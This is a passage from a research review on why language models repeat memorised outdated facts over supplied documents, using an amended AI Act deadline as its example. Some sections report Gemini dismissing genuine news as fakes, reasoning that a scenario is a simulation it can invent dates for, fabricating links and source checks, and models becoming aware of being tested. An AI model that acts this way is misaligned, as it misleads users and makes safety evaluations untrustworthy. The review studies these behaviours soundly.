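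The researchers tested whether models kept the old answer partly because it appeared in the documents. When they removed it, most models gave the old answer less often. They also added the old answer after documents under the label "Unrelated text", which a human reader would ignore. On one set of questions, this raised Llama 2 7B's failure rate from 0.4% to 12%.

Kortukov and colleagues call this parametric bias. The added text is good evidence that the presence of the old answer matters, but it's less clear how much of the effect is due to memory, because neither change to the documents tested whether an equally plausible name that the model had not memorised would have misled it as often. Removing the old answer also hardly ever led the model to the right one. It usually gave a different wrong answer, so in some cases it had probably already misread the document.

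The finding matters for legal texts because they often repeat the wording they replace. An amending act may quote the words it deletes, a revision note may record that a deadline moved from one date to another, and a consolidated text may keep the old wording in a footnote. Software changelogs and updated medical guidelines do much the same. In the amended AI Act, the old date remains as the general rule in Article 113.

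Kortukov and colleagues give a rough estimate of how common this is. For questions whose answers change over time, they searched the web page that gives the current answer for the answer each model had memorised. They found it in 23 to 33% of cases, or about 10 to 21% excluding memorised answers that were still correct.

A notice explaining the postponement might not help the officer, because it would probably also mention the old date, and having the old answer in the context raised the failure rate in these tests. No study seems to have measured whether the explanation in such a notice helps more than the old date hurts. A user can cause the same problem by asking whether the duties still start in August 2026, since the question contains the old answer.

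### Facts that keep changing

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, found that models give up a fact less easily if it has changed before. They used the number of edits to a fact in the Wikidata database as a sign of how changeable it is, and compared about 2,500 facts that had never been edited with about 2,500 that had. They took passages from Wikipedia, replaced the answer in some of them with a similar one, and checked whether three models with 7 billion parameters adopted the passage's answer.

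Llama 2 switched to the passage's answer in 78% of cases for static facts and 61% for changeable ones. The same gap was 19 points for Mistral and 17 for Qwen2. The number of edits predicted resistance better than the subject's popularity did. Marjanović and colleagues think the training data contains several competing answers to such questions, which makes it harder for one passage to establish another answer.

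This result is weak evidence that frequently amended rules are harder to correct. All the factors together explained only about 14% of the variation. The share of cases in which Llama 2 repeated its own answer despite the passage rose only from 6.2% to 9.4%, so most of the lost cases must have ended in some third answer. Without a passage, the models were right on only 7 to 13% of these questions, which suggests that many of the answers they repeated were wrong guesses rather than outdated facts. Marjanović and colleagues also expect the effect to be smaller in larger models.

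### Why an old edition may be stored more strongly

For about two years before the amendment, law-firm newsletters, slides and compliance guides repeated the AI Act's original dates. A model trained in late 2026 would learn from all of that text but only a few months of text with the new dates. If repetition strengthens memory, the model would recall the old dates more readily, even if it had also learned the new ones.

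*Dated Data* provides direct evidence for the imbalance. It used monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 to measure which month's text each model predicted best. The RedPajama models had trained on a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet they predicted the versions from mid-2019 best. This happened because more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the training data were versions from before 2023, most of them picked up by general web crawls.

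The number of copies seems to be the cause. The Pile, the training data for Pythia, includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and Pythia predicted text from that month best. A second version of Pythia, trained on the same data with duplicates removed, best predicted text from an earlier date. These are older models with public training data, and current developers may well filter their data differently.

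The argument from here on is inference. *Dated Data* measured how well models predict old text, not whether they repeat old facts, and used the tax code only as an illustration. The frequency results suggest that repetition makes a fact harder to override, but they concern capitals that have not changed. No study here traces an amended rule from its copies in the training data to an answer that contradicts a supplied document.

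In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of state or chief executive. They included only cases where a model could give the newer name when the question included a date. Without the date, four small open models still preferred the older name in 4 to 10% of these cases. Adding a date restored the newer name in 61 to 81% of these failures, so the model had stored the newer fact in those cases. Hossain and colleagues suspect that models prefer the older names because they have seen them more often, but tested this only indirectly.

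The preference can be much stronger after a sweeping legal change. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, and Bình Dương became part of Ho Chi Minh City. In *ViAdminShift*, Lam and Anh (2026) asked 67 models about the new map without giving them any documents. At least 20 knew of the reform. Yet when asked, without a date, which province an old address belongs to, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Including a post-reform date in the question raised this share to as much as 100% in some models.

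The position of the date mattered too. Lam and Anh put the current date in the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation. With reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100% of the addresses. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. An old address may make the old answer more likely, because its ward and former province appear together in decades of Vietnamese text. The imbalance of copies would also lead one to expect the old answer.

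However, models do not always remember an older edition of a text better than the current one. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) compared questions about current medical guidelines with questions about earlier editions. Accuracy on the earlier editions was 25 to 54% of accuracy on the current ones. Some of this gap may arise because the questions named the year of the edition, so a model had to remember which edition made a recommendation as well as the recommendation itself.

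## What happens inside the model when memory and document disagree?

A model scores every possible next word, and anything that makes it more likely to keep an old answer does so by changing those scores.

### From scores to a word

To write each token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

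P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_v)

Here z_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary.

Suppose the compliance officer's chatbot has written "The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2" and now needs a month. The date it memorised is 2 August 2026, and the pasted Act gives 2 December 2027. Let "August" have an invented score of 3.0 and "December" 2.5, with all other tokens too low to matter. Then

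P(August) = exp(3.0) / (exp(3.0) + exp(2.5)) = 20.1 / 32.3 ≈ 62%

and "December" gets the other 38%. If a part of the model that copies from the pasted article now adds 1.0 to "December", its score becomes 3.5 and the probabilities swap, to 38% for "August" and 62% for "December".

A chatbot that always writes the most probable token would answer "August" every time before this change and "December" every time after it. One that picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities would still answer "August" 38% of the time after the change, so the officer could ask the same question about the same document twice and get different dates.

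### What adds to the scores

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass a list of numbers (a vector) for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector:

x_ℓ = x_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

where x_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, a_ℓ is what that layer's attention heads add, and m_ℓ is what its feed-forward network adds. (Papers usually call this network a feed-forward layer.) After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's vector into logits. Apart from a rescaling step, this operation is linear, so the logit of "December" is a sum of contributions from all the attention heads and feed-forward layers. Researchers can therefore estimate how much each part raised or lowered the score of a given word.

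An attention head brings in information from elsewhere in the context, mostly from the tokens to which it gives the most weight. If a head puts most of its weight on "December" in the pasted article and adds information identifying that word, the model's score for "December" rises. A feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes these layers as the main carriers of factual recall and as something close to a store of keys and values. When the vector matches a stored pattern (the key), the layer adds the associated information (the value).

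Comparing models with and without attention provides evidence that attention copies information from the supplied text. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compares attention models with state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of going back to individual tokens. Each model received a text containing a planted falsehood. On the 31-line items, nine attention models repeated the falsehood 91.1% of the time on average, while five state-space models did so 52.9% of the time. The gap also appeared between models of similar size trained on the same data, even on facts that both had learned. The comparison provides much less evidence about recall, because both kinds of model failed nearly all the questions about obscure facts.

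### Memory heads and context heads

Attention also seems to play a part in recall. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on capital-city questions the models could answer correctly. They put a false sentence such as "The capital of France is Rome" before each question, then switched off parts of the model by setting their output to zero.

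In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, switching off early feed-forward layers changed the probability of the answer a lot, but switching off late ones changed it little or not at all. In the middle and late layers, the attention heads mattered most. Jin and colleagues propose that early feed-forward layers add stored information to the vectors for the prompt's words, and later attention heads retrieve that information for the answer. The vector for "France" would then contain something about Paris by the time a head uses it.

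The researchers next blocked the final token's attention to particular words. When GPT-2 XL was going to answer Paris, blocking attention to "Rome" made Paris more likely, and blocking attention to "France" in the same false sentence made Paris less likely. The sentence therefore contributed to both answers, since the model could copy "Rome" from it and recall Paris from "France". A pasted statute may have the same effect, because it contains the new date but also names the Act and the high-risk systems, which could trigger recall of the old date.

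Jin and colleagues then scored each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads by how much it contributed to each kind of answer. They called the top 5% for memorised answers "memory heads" and the top 5% for answers from the text "context heads". To test whether such heads affect the answer, they switched off those that worked against memory. Across eight models, the average share of memorised answers rose from 49.7% to 93.7%. This is good causal evidence for one simple task, though Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may also have other functions.

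Another of their experiments is closer to the officer's case. They gave GPT-2 XL one sentence with the real capital and one with a false capital, and it chose the real one 97.6% of the time. It no longer drew this answer from the country's name but copied it from the sentence with the real capital. If larger models do the same, a chatbot that answers "August 2026" may have copied the date from the general rule in Article 113, with its memory affecting only which of the two dates it copied. That would fit the earlier finding that a document corrects a model less reliably when it also contains the old answer.

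### Heads that change sides

The division into memory heads and context heads proved less stable than it first appeared. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) introduced ParaConflict, the dataset that the 31-model study later used. Each question appears in three versions: with no conflicting text, with one false sentence, and with a coherent passage that supports the false answer.

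Researchers switched off attention heads one at a time, mainly in Google's small Gemma model, and measured how the probability of the false answer given in the text changed. The table shows the four heads whose removal raised that probability most when the text was a single sentence.

| Head | Change with one false sentence | Change with a coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
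| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

With the single sentence, all four heads held the false answer back. With the coherent passage, the last two supported it. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads". Under the earlier definition, heads that hold back the text's answer would be memory heads, but the reversal is the same whichever label one uses.)

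Switching off whole parts of a layer produced a similar reversal. Removing almost any part made the real capital less likely when there was no conflict, but more likely when the model was given a coherent conflicting passage. The increase is partly expected, because Gemma gave the real capital a probability of only about 3% with that passage, so nearly any disruption to its copying could raise it.

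The effects don't simply add up either. Switching off the most helpful component raised the real capital's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues argue that what a head does depends on what earlier layers pass to it, so removing one can change the role of another.

They also worked out why training would produce heads with both roles. Their simplified transformer has two layers with one head each, and it learns two tasks: to recall the answer that goes with a subject, and to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. They proved that such a model can do both tasks perfectly and, under further simplifications, that ordinary training leads the second layer to combine them. When a prompt calls for both at once, the model gives the recalled answer if

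exp(C1) × C3 < exp(C2) × C4

and the copied answer otherwise. C1 and C2 set how strongly the head attends to the copyable word and to the subject, while C3 and C4 set how much each of these then raises the score of its answer. With invented values of C1 = 2, C3 = 1, C2 = 1 and C4 = 2, the two sides are 7.4 and 5.4, so the model copies. If C4 rises to 3, the right side becomes 8.2 and the model recalls.

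Li and colleagues note that these strengths depend partly on how many examples of each task the model trained on. This fits the finding that models keep frequent facts more often. Each repetition of the AI Act's original dates might slightly strengthen the stored link. However, the proof covers a toy model, and the real strengths would differ between prompts.

### When the model loses what it copied

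All of these tests used false text and very short answers. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied longer answers based on accurate documents. They ran Llama 2 7B Chat on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that people had labeled hallucinated if the supplied documents contradicted or did not support them, and truthful otherwise.

The study used two measures. The first estimates how much each attention head helps the model use the document. It takes the 10% of the document's tokens to which the head gives the most weight and calculates how similar their final vectors are to the vector of the word the model is writing. The second estimates how much each feed-forward layer changes the prediction. It uses the logit lens, which converts a vector from the middle of the model into word probabilities as if it had come from the last layer, and compares the probabilities before and after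 the feed-forward layer.

In hallucinated answers, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads scored lower on the first measure than they did in truthful ones. Heads that specialise in copying tended to show larger differences (a correlation of 0.41). The late feed-forward layers scored higher on the second measure in hallucinated answers. The researchers then added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the late feed-forward layers. Both changes made truthful answers less likely, and by much more than the same changes to other heads and layers.

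Sun, Zang and colleagues conclude that copying heads sometimes miss the relevant passage, but that the model more often loses the information after a head has found it. If so, a chatbot could attend to the right line of Article 113 and still write the old date, and highlighting the line might not fix the error.

Both measures are indirect. A hallucinated word is by definition poorly supported by the document, so its vector would probably be less similar to the document's tokens even if every head worked normally. This may be why nearly all the heads showed a difference. The second measure shows how much a feed-forward layer changed the prediction, but not whether it added a stored fact. The intervention is stronger evidence, but hallucinations also include inventions and misreadings, so the study isn't specifically about outdated answers.

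This result is also in some tension with the GPT-2 XL experiments, in which switching off late feed-forward layers made little difference. Both results can be true, since a component that normally contributes little may still do damage when amplified, and the models and tasks were very different. We don't yet know how much late feed-forward layers contribute to a stale answer.

### How late the two answers separate

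The logit lens can also trace the competition from layer to layer. Fouilhé and colleagues applied it to their 31 models, using 500 capital-city prompts for each condition. At each layer they calculated

Δ_ℓ = log P(answer in the text) − log P(memorised answer)

A positive value means the text's answer is ahead at that layer. In all the model families, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

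*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) found an even later split when both answers came from memory. The researchers trained GPT-2 XL on invented biographies, some of which gave two different universities or employers for the same person, and compared it with a version trained without the contradictions. Confidence in the answers rose at the same pace in both versions until layer 40 of 48, then fell only in the version trained on contradictions. Three other small models showed the same pattern. A chatbot whose training data included both sets of AI Act dates could have this kind of conflict before the officer pastes anything.

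But a preference that becomes readable in late layers may have its cause much earlier. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) changed the model's answers by intervening in early layers. They recorded the model's internal vectors when a false answer appeared in a relevant sentence and when it appeared in an irrelevant one, then averaged the difference. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's vectors moved it towards recall, and subtracting it moved it towards copying. In Gemma 2 2B, adding it at layer 6 raised the share of correct memorised answers on PopQA from near zero to 66%, even though the text confidently stated a false answer.

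Restoring recall took a much stronger intervention than inducing copying, with a multiplier of 30 instead of 3. It worked only on the tokens of the false answer, and it made the model's text less fluent. Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to trigger. They may have contributed to this result by prompting the models to copy the answer from the context whenever one was present. Still, the result is consistent with the high rates at which recent models follow a single false sentence.

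### What training contributes

Instruction tuning is the stage of post-training in which a model learns from example requests and good responses. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) found that this training first makes a model rely more on supplied text and then less, even though many of the requests come with a text to use. As Llama 2 7B trained on a common set of instructions called TULU, the share of its answers that followed a text contradicting its memory rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. Meanwhile, its scores on standard tests, including one for reading comprehension, kept improving. Pythia and Mistral models of about the same size showed the same rise and fall, as did training on two other instruction sets.

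The researchers ruled out several explanations. The decline often began well before the model had finished its first pass through the training data, so ordinary overfitting was unlikely. It persisted on questions about capitals after they removed every example that mentioned countries or their capitals. It also persisted when they kept only the examples that came with a text.

How training changes a model's reliance on supplied text depends on whether the model needs that text to answer the training examples. If an example says that someone called Emmy plays the violin and asks which instrument Emmy plays, only the text can supply the answer. If it says the same about Einstein, the model may already know the answer. Early in training, the model does badly on examples like Emmy's, so they have the most influence on its weights and increase its reliance on the text. Once it handles those well,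 examples like Einstein's have more influence, and the model can improve on them by using what it memorised. Goyal and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that in a one-layer transformer the first training step shifts attention towards the text and the second shifts it back towards the subject of the question.

A test of this explanation removed the quarter of the training examples that the model could answer most easily without the text. Reliance on the text then barely fell, which is fairly strong evidence for the explanation. The problem may be hard to avoid with ordinary documents because most of them agree with what a model has memorised, so training on them gives it little practice in following a document that disagrees.

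*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) partly confirms the finding. The researchers hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked eight open models about it. Most models did worse after instruction tuning, but they recovered when the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that show which words come from the user and which from the assistant. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the share of expected keywords in the answer rose from 92.1% with the template to 95.8% without it. The template also shifted attention from the user's words towards the assistant's. The hidden sentence did not contradict the models' memory, so the test shows that tuning can make models less reliable at finding supplied information, but not that they replace it with memorised facts.

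The shift in attention may help explain why GPT-5.5 resisted a false sentence more when it had given an answer itself than when the user only reported one. A model that gives more weight to the assistant's words would behave this way, but nobody has measured GPT-5.5's attention.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training had mixed effects, including lower reliance on memory in Qwen3. These 2026 results are a good reason to doubt that post-training always ends in the same place, but they don't refute the rise and fall that Goyal and colleagues found. Fouilhé and colleagues compared only the start and end of post-training, whereas Goyal and colleagues followed what happened in between. Llama 2 also ended slightly above its starting point, at 35% against 30%, so a rise and fall could have happened in Qwen3 as well. Fouilhé and colleagues also used prompts without a chat template, which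 may have hidden some of the effect.

### From small open models to commercial ones

Outside researchers can't run these experiments on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the companies don't release the weights. Jeripity Venkata attributes the behaviour of commercial models to memory heads and overactive feed-forward layers, but tested those models only through their public interfaces. The explanation therefore rests on studies of much smaller and older models.

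The general picture probably holds for commercial models too. They are likely transformers, and if so, their scores are also sums of contributions from attention heads and feed-forward layers. The two answers separated late in four model families, at sizes from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, so they may well do the same in larger models.

Findings about the balance between copying and recall are harder to apply to other models. GPT-2 XL gave the real capital in 59% of cases despite a false sentence in the prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always followed the false sentence. The tests used different facts and prompts, but the size of the gap suggests that the newer model gives supplied text far more weight. Model size may also matter. Farahani and colleagues could shift a 1-billion-parameter model much less than two 2-billion-parameter models, and they suggest that the mechanism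 may emerge only in larger models.

Individual heads are an even weaker basis for generalising. Pham and colleagues found heads that specialise in one of two competing facts far more often with invented biographies than with real-world conflicts, so experiments on artificial facts may make the mechanism look more clear-cut than it is. A signal can also fail to transfer between tasks within the same model. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (*That's Deprecated!*, 2025) trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors of small Llama 3 models to tell whether an answer came from memory or from the prompt. It worked well on the kind of question it was trained on. On programming tasks it mostly did no better than chance, though it reached 80.65% at one layer of the largest model.

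Many current chatbots also reason in writing before they answer, but these experiments tested only single words or short answers. If the officer's chatbot begins its reasoning with "I recall that the high-risk duties start in August 2026", the old date becomes part of its context, and attention heads can then copy it just as they can copy the new date from the Act. The reasoning could instead quote the amended line of Article 113 and make "December" the easier word to copy.

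## Why do some models treat recent documents as fiction?

A reasoning model can also read the new text accurately and then write that it must be fake. The best-known case involves Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, who got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. According to a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana republished, Karpathy told the model, whose pretraining data ended in 2024, that the date was 17 November 2025, and it replied that he was trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and Google search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in the images.

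Karpathy then noticed that the model's search tool was off. With the tool on, Gemini 3 looked up the news, confirmed the headlines Karpathy had shown it and wrote "My internal clock was wrong."

Here too, the current text was in the context and the model kept its memorised answer. But it argued against the new information in detail, so it hadn't overlooked that information or lost it between layers. "Disbelief" here describes only what the model writes, not whether it has beliefs. We can't tell from one user's account of one conversation why the search tool made the difference. Gemini 3 may give more weight to its own search results than to a user's uploads, or the results may have contained more evidence.

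### Doubts in the reasoning, sensible answers

Search results don't always stop a model from treating recent events as fiction. In February 2026 a regular user of Gemini 3 Pro posted extracts from the model's visible reasoning on a discussion forum. The user had asked who leads the Department of War. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the search results referred to a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice-president, which "screams alternate reality or satire". Its answer still correctly named Pete Hegseth.

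When the user asked which language models were at the frontier, the model's reasoning described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative, though both existed. On a question about Vance hosting a talk show, its reasoning described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and suggested that the model was being tested. The prompt gave the current time as 12 February 2026, and the reasoning treated this as further evidence of a test.

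Yet the user reported that the final answers were nearly always reasonable. One extract suggests this was because the model planned to answer from the supplied data as "current reality". It treated the search results as the premises of an exercise, and the right answer to the exercise was also the true one. A model can therefore disbelieve a document in its reasoning and still answer from it without objection, although some models do object to a document's value while reporting it. A test that grades only final answers would count most of these cases as successes.

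The doubts still take time and computing power, and they may make a model less careful. Google DeepMind published extracts from Gemini's reasoning in artificial test scenarios, including the line "I can just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation". Something similar may have happened in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Gemini offered to add references to a website, supplied links that led nowhere, and then gave reasons for treating 2026 as the future. The mistaken date may not have caused the false links, since models also invent references for other reasons.

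### The cutoff as the default date

The simplest explanation is that a model treats the end of its training data as the present unless something tells it otherwise. On 6 June 2025, a developer used three different prompts to ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for the current time through Google's API. The model gave dates in May 2024, July 2024 and October 2023, according to *Importance of time information in Gemini and current time handling* (2025).

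Users of Google's developer forum describe what happens when a document contradicts this default:

- In March 2025, Gemini 2.5 called a screenshot of a phone showing the date "hypothetical" (*Time craziness from the past*).
- It told another user that the year on a security-camera picture was wrong (*Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*).
- Around January 2026, a model in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, attributed a 2026 date in a log to a bug (*Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*).
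- Gemini 2.5 wrote that checks against the New York Times and the Associated Press put the date at 20 June 2024 (*Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024?*). It had either invented these checks or received old pages.

In these anecdotes, the model explained away quite different kinds of evidence and kept the same default date. The anecdotes come from people with a complaint, so they can't show how common the problem is.

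Models could also treat the amended AI Act as fiction, because the amending regulation has 2026 in its number. A model that assumes the year is 2024 might call the text a hypothetical amendment and still report the December 2027 date correctly.

But every model has a cutoff, so a default date alone doesn't explain why some models keep to it despite contrary evidence. The best evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, published in June 2026. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers. The researchers used 800 prompts that asked models to summarise documents dated 2026. A second model then counted how often "date confusion" appeared, defined as any scepticism, in the reasoning or the answer, that it really was 2026.

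The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the pretrained base model of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only which model had written the example answers. The copy trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro showed date confusion. The copy trained on answers from the training set of Olmo 3, an open model without the trait, did not, and neither did the copies trained on answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

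All the copies had the same pretraining and cutoff, so the cutoff can't be the whole cause. The Olmo answers are unlikely to have taught the model about 2026, because the models that wrote them, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, date from early 2025. The default date probably comes from pretraining, while the habit of defending it comes largely from imitating answers by a model that already did so.

### Training on artificial tests

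A second explanation is that developers train and test models in many invented settings, so a model learns to expect them. Gemini tends to read situations this way. Google DeepMind found that when Gemini recognised a scenario as contrived, its reasoning called it a puzzle, simulation, trap or safety test. Gemini behaved worse than usual when it called the scenario a puzzle or simulation, and better when it called it a trap or safety test. Researchers had in fact invented these scenarios, so Gemini was right to see them as contrived.

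To find out which example answers passed on date confusion, Google DeepMind chose groups of prompts and replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's, or the reverse, only within each group.

| Prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer … | Number, out of 10,000 | Effect of the swap on date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| mentions a date | 734 | Gemini's answers here were enough to cause it; Olmo's answers here removed it |
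| mentions a possible simulation | 2,327 | No more than expected |
| plays a role | 540 | No more than expected |
| refuses the request | 210 | No more than expected |

The result suggests that date confusion comes from something specific in how Gemini writes about dates. If a general suspicion of simulations were the cause, the second group should have mattered most. But deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect, so the rest of Gemini's answers must carry the trait too. The researchers suggest that the trait is consistent with the persona those answers convey.

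The experiment shows how date confusion passes from one model to the next, but not how it began. Artificial tests could have produced it in an earlier Gemini model whose answers later models imitated. Such tests are common in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. But Gemini 3 Flash showed date confusion after supervised fine-tuning alone. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* also reports that the versions with and without the later training stages recognised tests at similar rates.

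Models from other companies may differ. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that signs of test awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. These figures concern tests in general, not recent documents, so they make this explanation more plausible for those models but don't confirm it.

### Training to resist planted text

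Companies also train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file. One reader of the February post wondered whether this training had made Gemini treat anything strange in a document as suspect. It might have, if it taught the model to distrust surprising content as well as to ignore instructions in it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did express broader suspicion in AI Village, a project in which AI agents work together. According to a comment under Google DeepMind's post, it wrote of "a hostile, intelligent adversary" and "reality fabrication".

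Little direct evidence supports this explanation. Of the groups in the table, refusals are the closest to defensive training, and swapping them had no special effect on date confusion. But refusing a harmful request is quite different from ignoring an instruction hidden in a document, so this result barely tests the idea.

### When doubt is reasonable

A model that accepted every document would be easy to deceive, and a model's memory often can't settle whether a recent report is true. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini about 20 news events, and the model reported no reliable knowledge of eight, including the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. A true report of that collapse and an invented report of another bridge falling would be equally new to such a model.

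Some models register a conflict internally even when they follow the text. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the instructions to Qwen3-8B. When the model used such a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. The researchers also used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to count how often words like "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers. These words appeared far more often when the model processed text based on a false fact than when it had received no fact.

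That signal could help a model detect a forgery, but a genuine amendment also contradicts the model's memory and would presumably trigger it too. Naming the source is more useful. "According to the document you supplied, the duties begin in December 2027" gives the officer the new date and shows where it came from, even if the model treats the document as doubtful.

Sutradhar and Roger also trained the model to stop doubting, by fine-tuning it on documents that treated thousands of false facts as true. On simple questions about facts it had not trained on, the share of answers that used the false fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. In one example, the trained model dismissed the true fact as outdated. The researchers wanted this result because they were looking for a way to give models false beliefs during safety tests. But a developer who rewarded a model simply for accepting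 new documents might get some of the same credulity.

### Telling an update from a forgery

Bayes' rule shows why piling up articles may not have helped Karpathy:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | genuine) / P(text | fake)

A model's starting assumption about the date can matter more than the quality of the evidence. Suppose a model assumes the year is 2024, and so starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a document from 2025 is genuine. If an article is five times as likely to look the way it does if it is genuine as if it is fake, one article raises the odds to 1 to 200, and three independent ones raise them to 1 to 8. But if one person supplied all three and could have forged them together, the second and third add little. If the model instead starts at even odds because it assumes people will use it long after its cutoff, a single article raises the odds to 5 to 1. These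 numbers are invented, and models don't necessarily calculate like this.

A trustworthy statement of today's date should therefore help most, and operators can put one in the system prompt. It may not work, though, since Gemini 3 took the stated date as a sign of a test. The date on a document is weaker evidence because a forger can write any date. Even an honest publication date can mislead because sites often update pages later, so the search filter in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) includes an instruction to the model not to rely on that date alone.

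A document's source is harder to fake if the model fetches the page itself. Anyone can alter a pasted copy of the AI Act, but a forger would have to break into the EU's website to change the official version. The model still has to take the source into account, though, and Gemini 3 listed spaceforce.mil, a US military address, among its red flags.

Several newspapers independently reporting the same change are better evidence than several pages copied from one press release. But the builder of an artificial test can make all its search results agree, so a model that already suspects a test can explain away any amount of agreement. To judge how much the agreement should count, the model would need a rough estimate of how often it meets such tests compared with ordinary users, and no study here measures whether models have such an estimate.

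### Models of late 2026

The problem persists, and it may not be limited to Google's models. A reader of Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test on open models and found date disbelief in Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, but not much more than in Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The reader gave no figures, so this is weak evidence about how the models compare.

The doubts seem to rarely lead to outdated answers when the document is short and the prompt states the date. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) gave models outdated claims about sport, such as which club a player belongs to, along with the current Wikipedia page. The facts had changed after the models' cutoffs. Gemma 4 endorsed the outdated claim in none of 50 cases and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in 1 of 50, while the smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 8 of 49. The experiment didn't count doubts in the models' reasoning, only their answers,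 so its results are compatible with the reader's finding about Gemma 4.

Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October 2026, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. There seem to be no published tests of date confusion in that model, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The June experiments suggest that Gemini 4 could have inherited the tendency to treat recent documents as fiction if Google fine-tuned it on answers from earlier Gemini models. However, Google DeepMind said in June that it planned to try improving safety behaviour through supervised fine-tuning, which may have changed this. A later training cutoff would not be enough to fix the problem, because it only moves the default date forward, and documents from after the new cutoff could still look like fiction.

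## How does an answer from memory come to carry a citation?

A model can cite a pasted document even when it has overlooked the document or written in its reasoning that the document must be fake. It writes a claim and chooses the citation separately, and the citation can depend on things that had no influence on the claim.

Some systems separate answering from citing more than others. In the simplest of several designs that Wallat and colleagues describe, the model answers from memory and the system then searches for passages that support the answer. In another, the model reads retrieved passages before it answers, but the system then runs a second search to add the citations. Neither kind of citation can show where the answer came from, because the search for citations begins after the answer is finished. Many current systems instead have the model write its citations along with the answer.

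The model writes one token at a time. Once the compliance officer's chatbot has written "The high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2026", the date is fixed, and the model can either end the sentence or add a citation. If the officer pasted only the AI Act, any citation will almost certainly be to the Act, even if the date came from memory.

Command R+, a model that Cohere built for RAG, first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, then writes the answer without citations, and finally writes it again with them.

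### Four ways to miscite the AI Act

The replies in this table are invented.

| Reply | Citation | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2026 | Article 113 of the pasted Act | The cited text gives later dates for these duties |
| The high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2026 | The original Act, or a web page about it, recalled from training | The source supports the date but is out of date, and the officer never supplied it |
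| The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 | Article 113 of the pasted Act, which the model did not use | Nothing visible, since the claim is right and the text supports it |
| A sentence in quotation marks with the new wording and an old date | Article 113 of the pasted Act | No edition of the Act contains this sentence |

If a chatbot gives the old date but cites the new Act, an officer can catch the error by reading the cited article to the end. A citation to the superseded edition is harder to catch, because an officer who looks it up will find the August 2026 date there. That citation is still unfaithful, because the superseded edition was never in the chatbot's context.

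When a model gives the correct date but cites a source it didn't use, the citation is post-rationalised. Wallat and colleagues suspected that models produce such citations by shallow matching, in which an answer they already have is paired with a passage that shares words with it, and designed an experiment to test this.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

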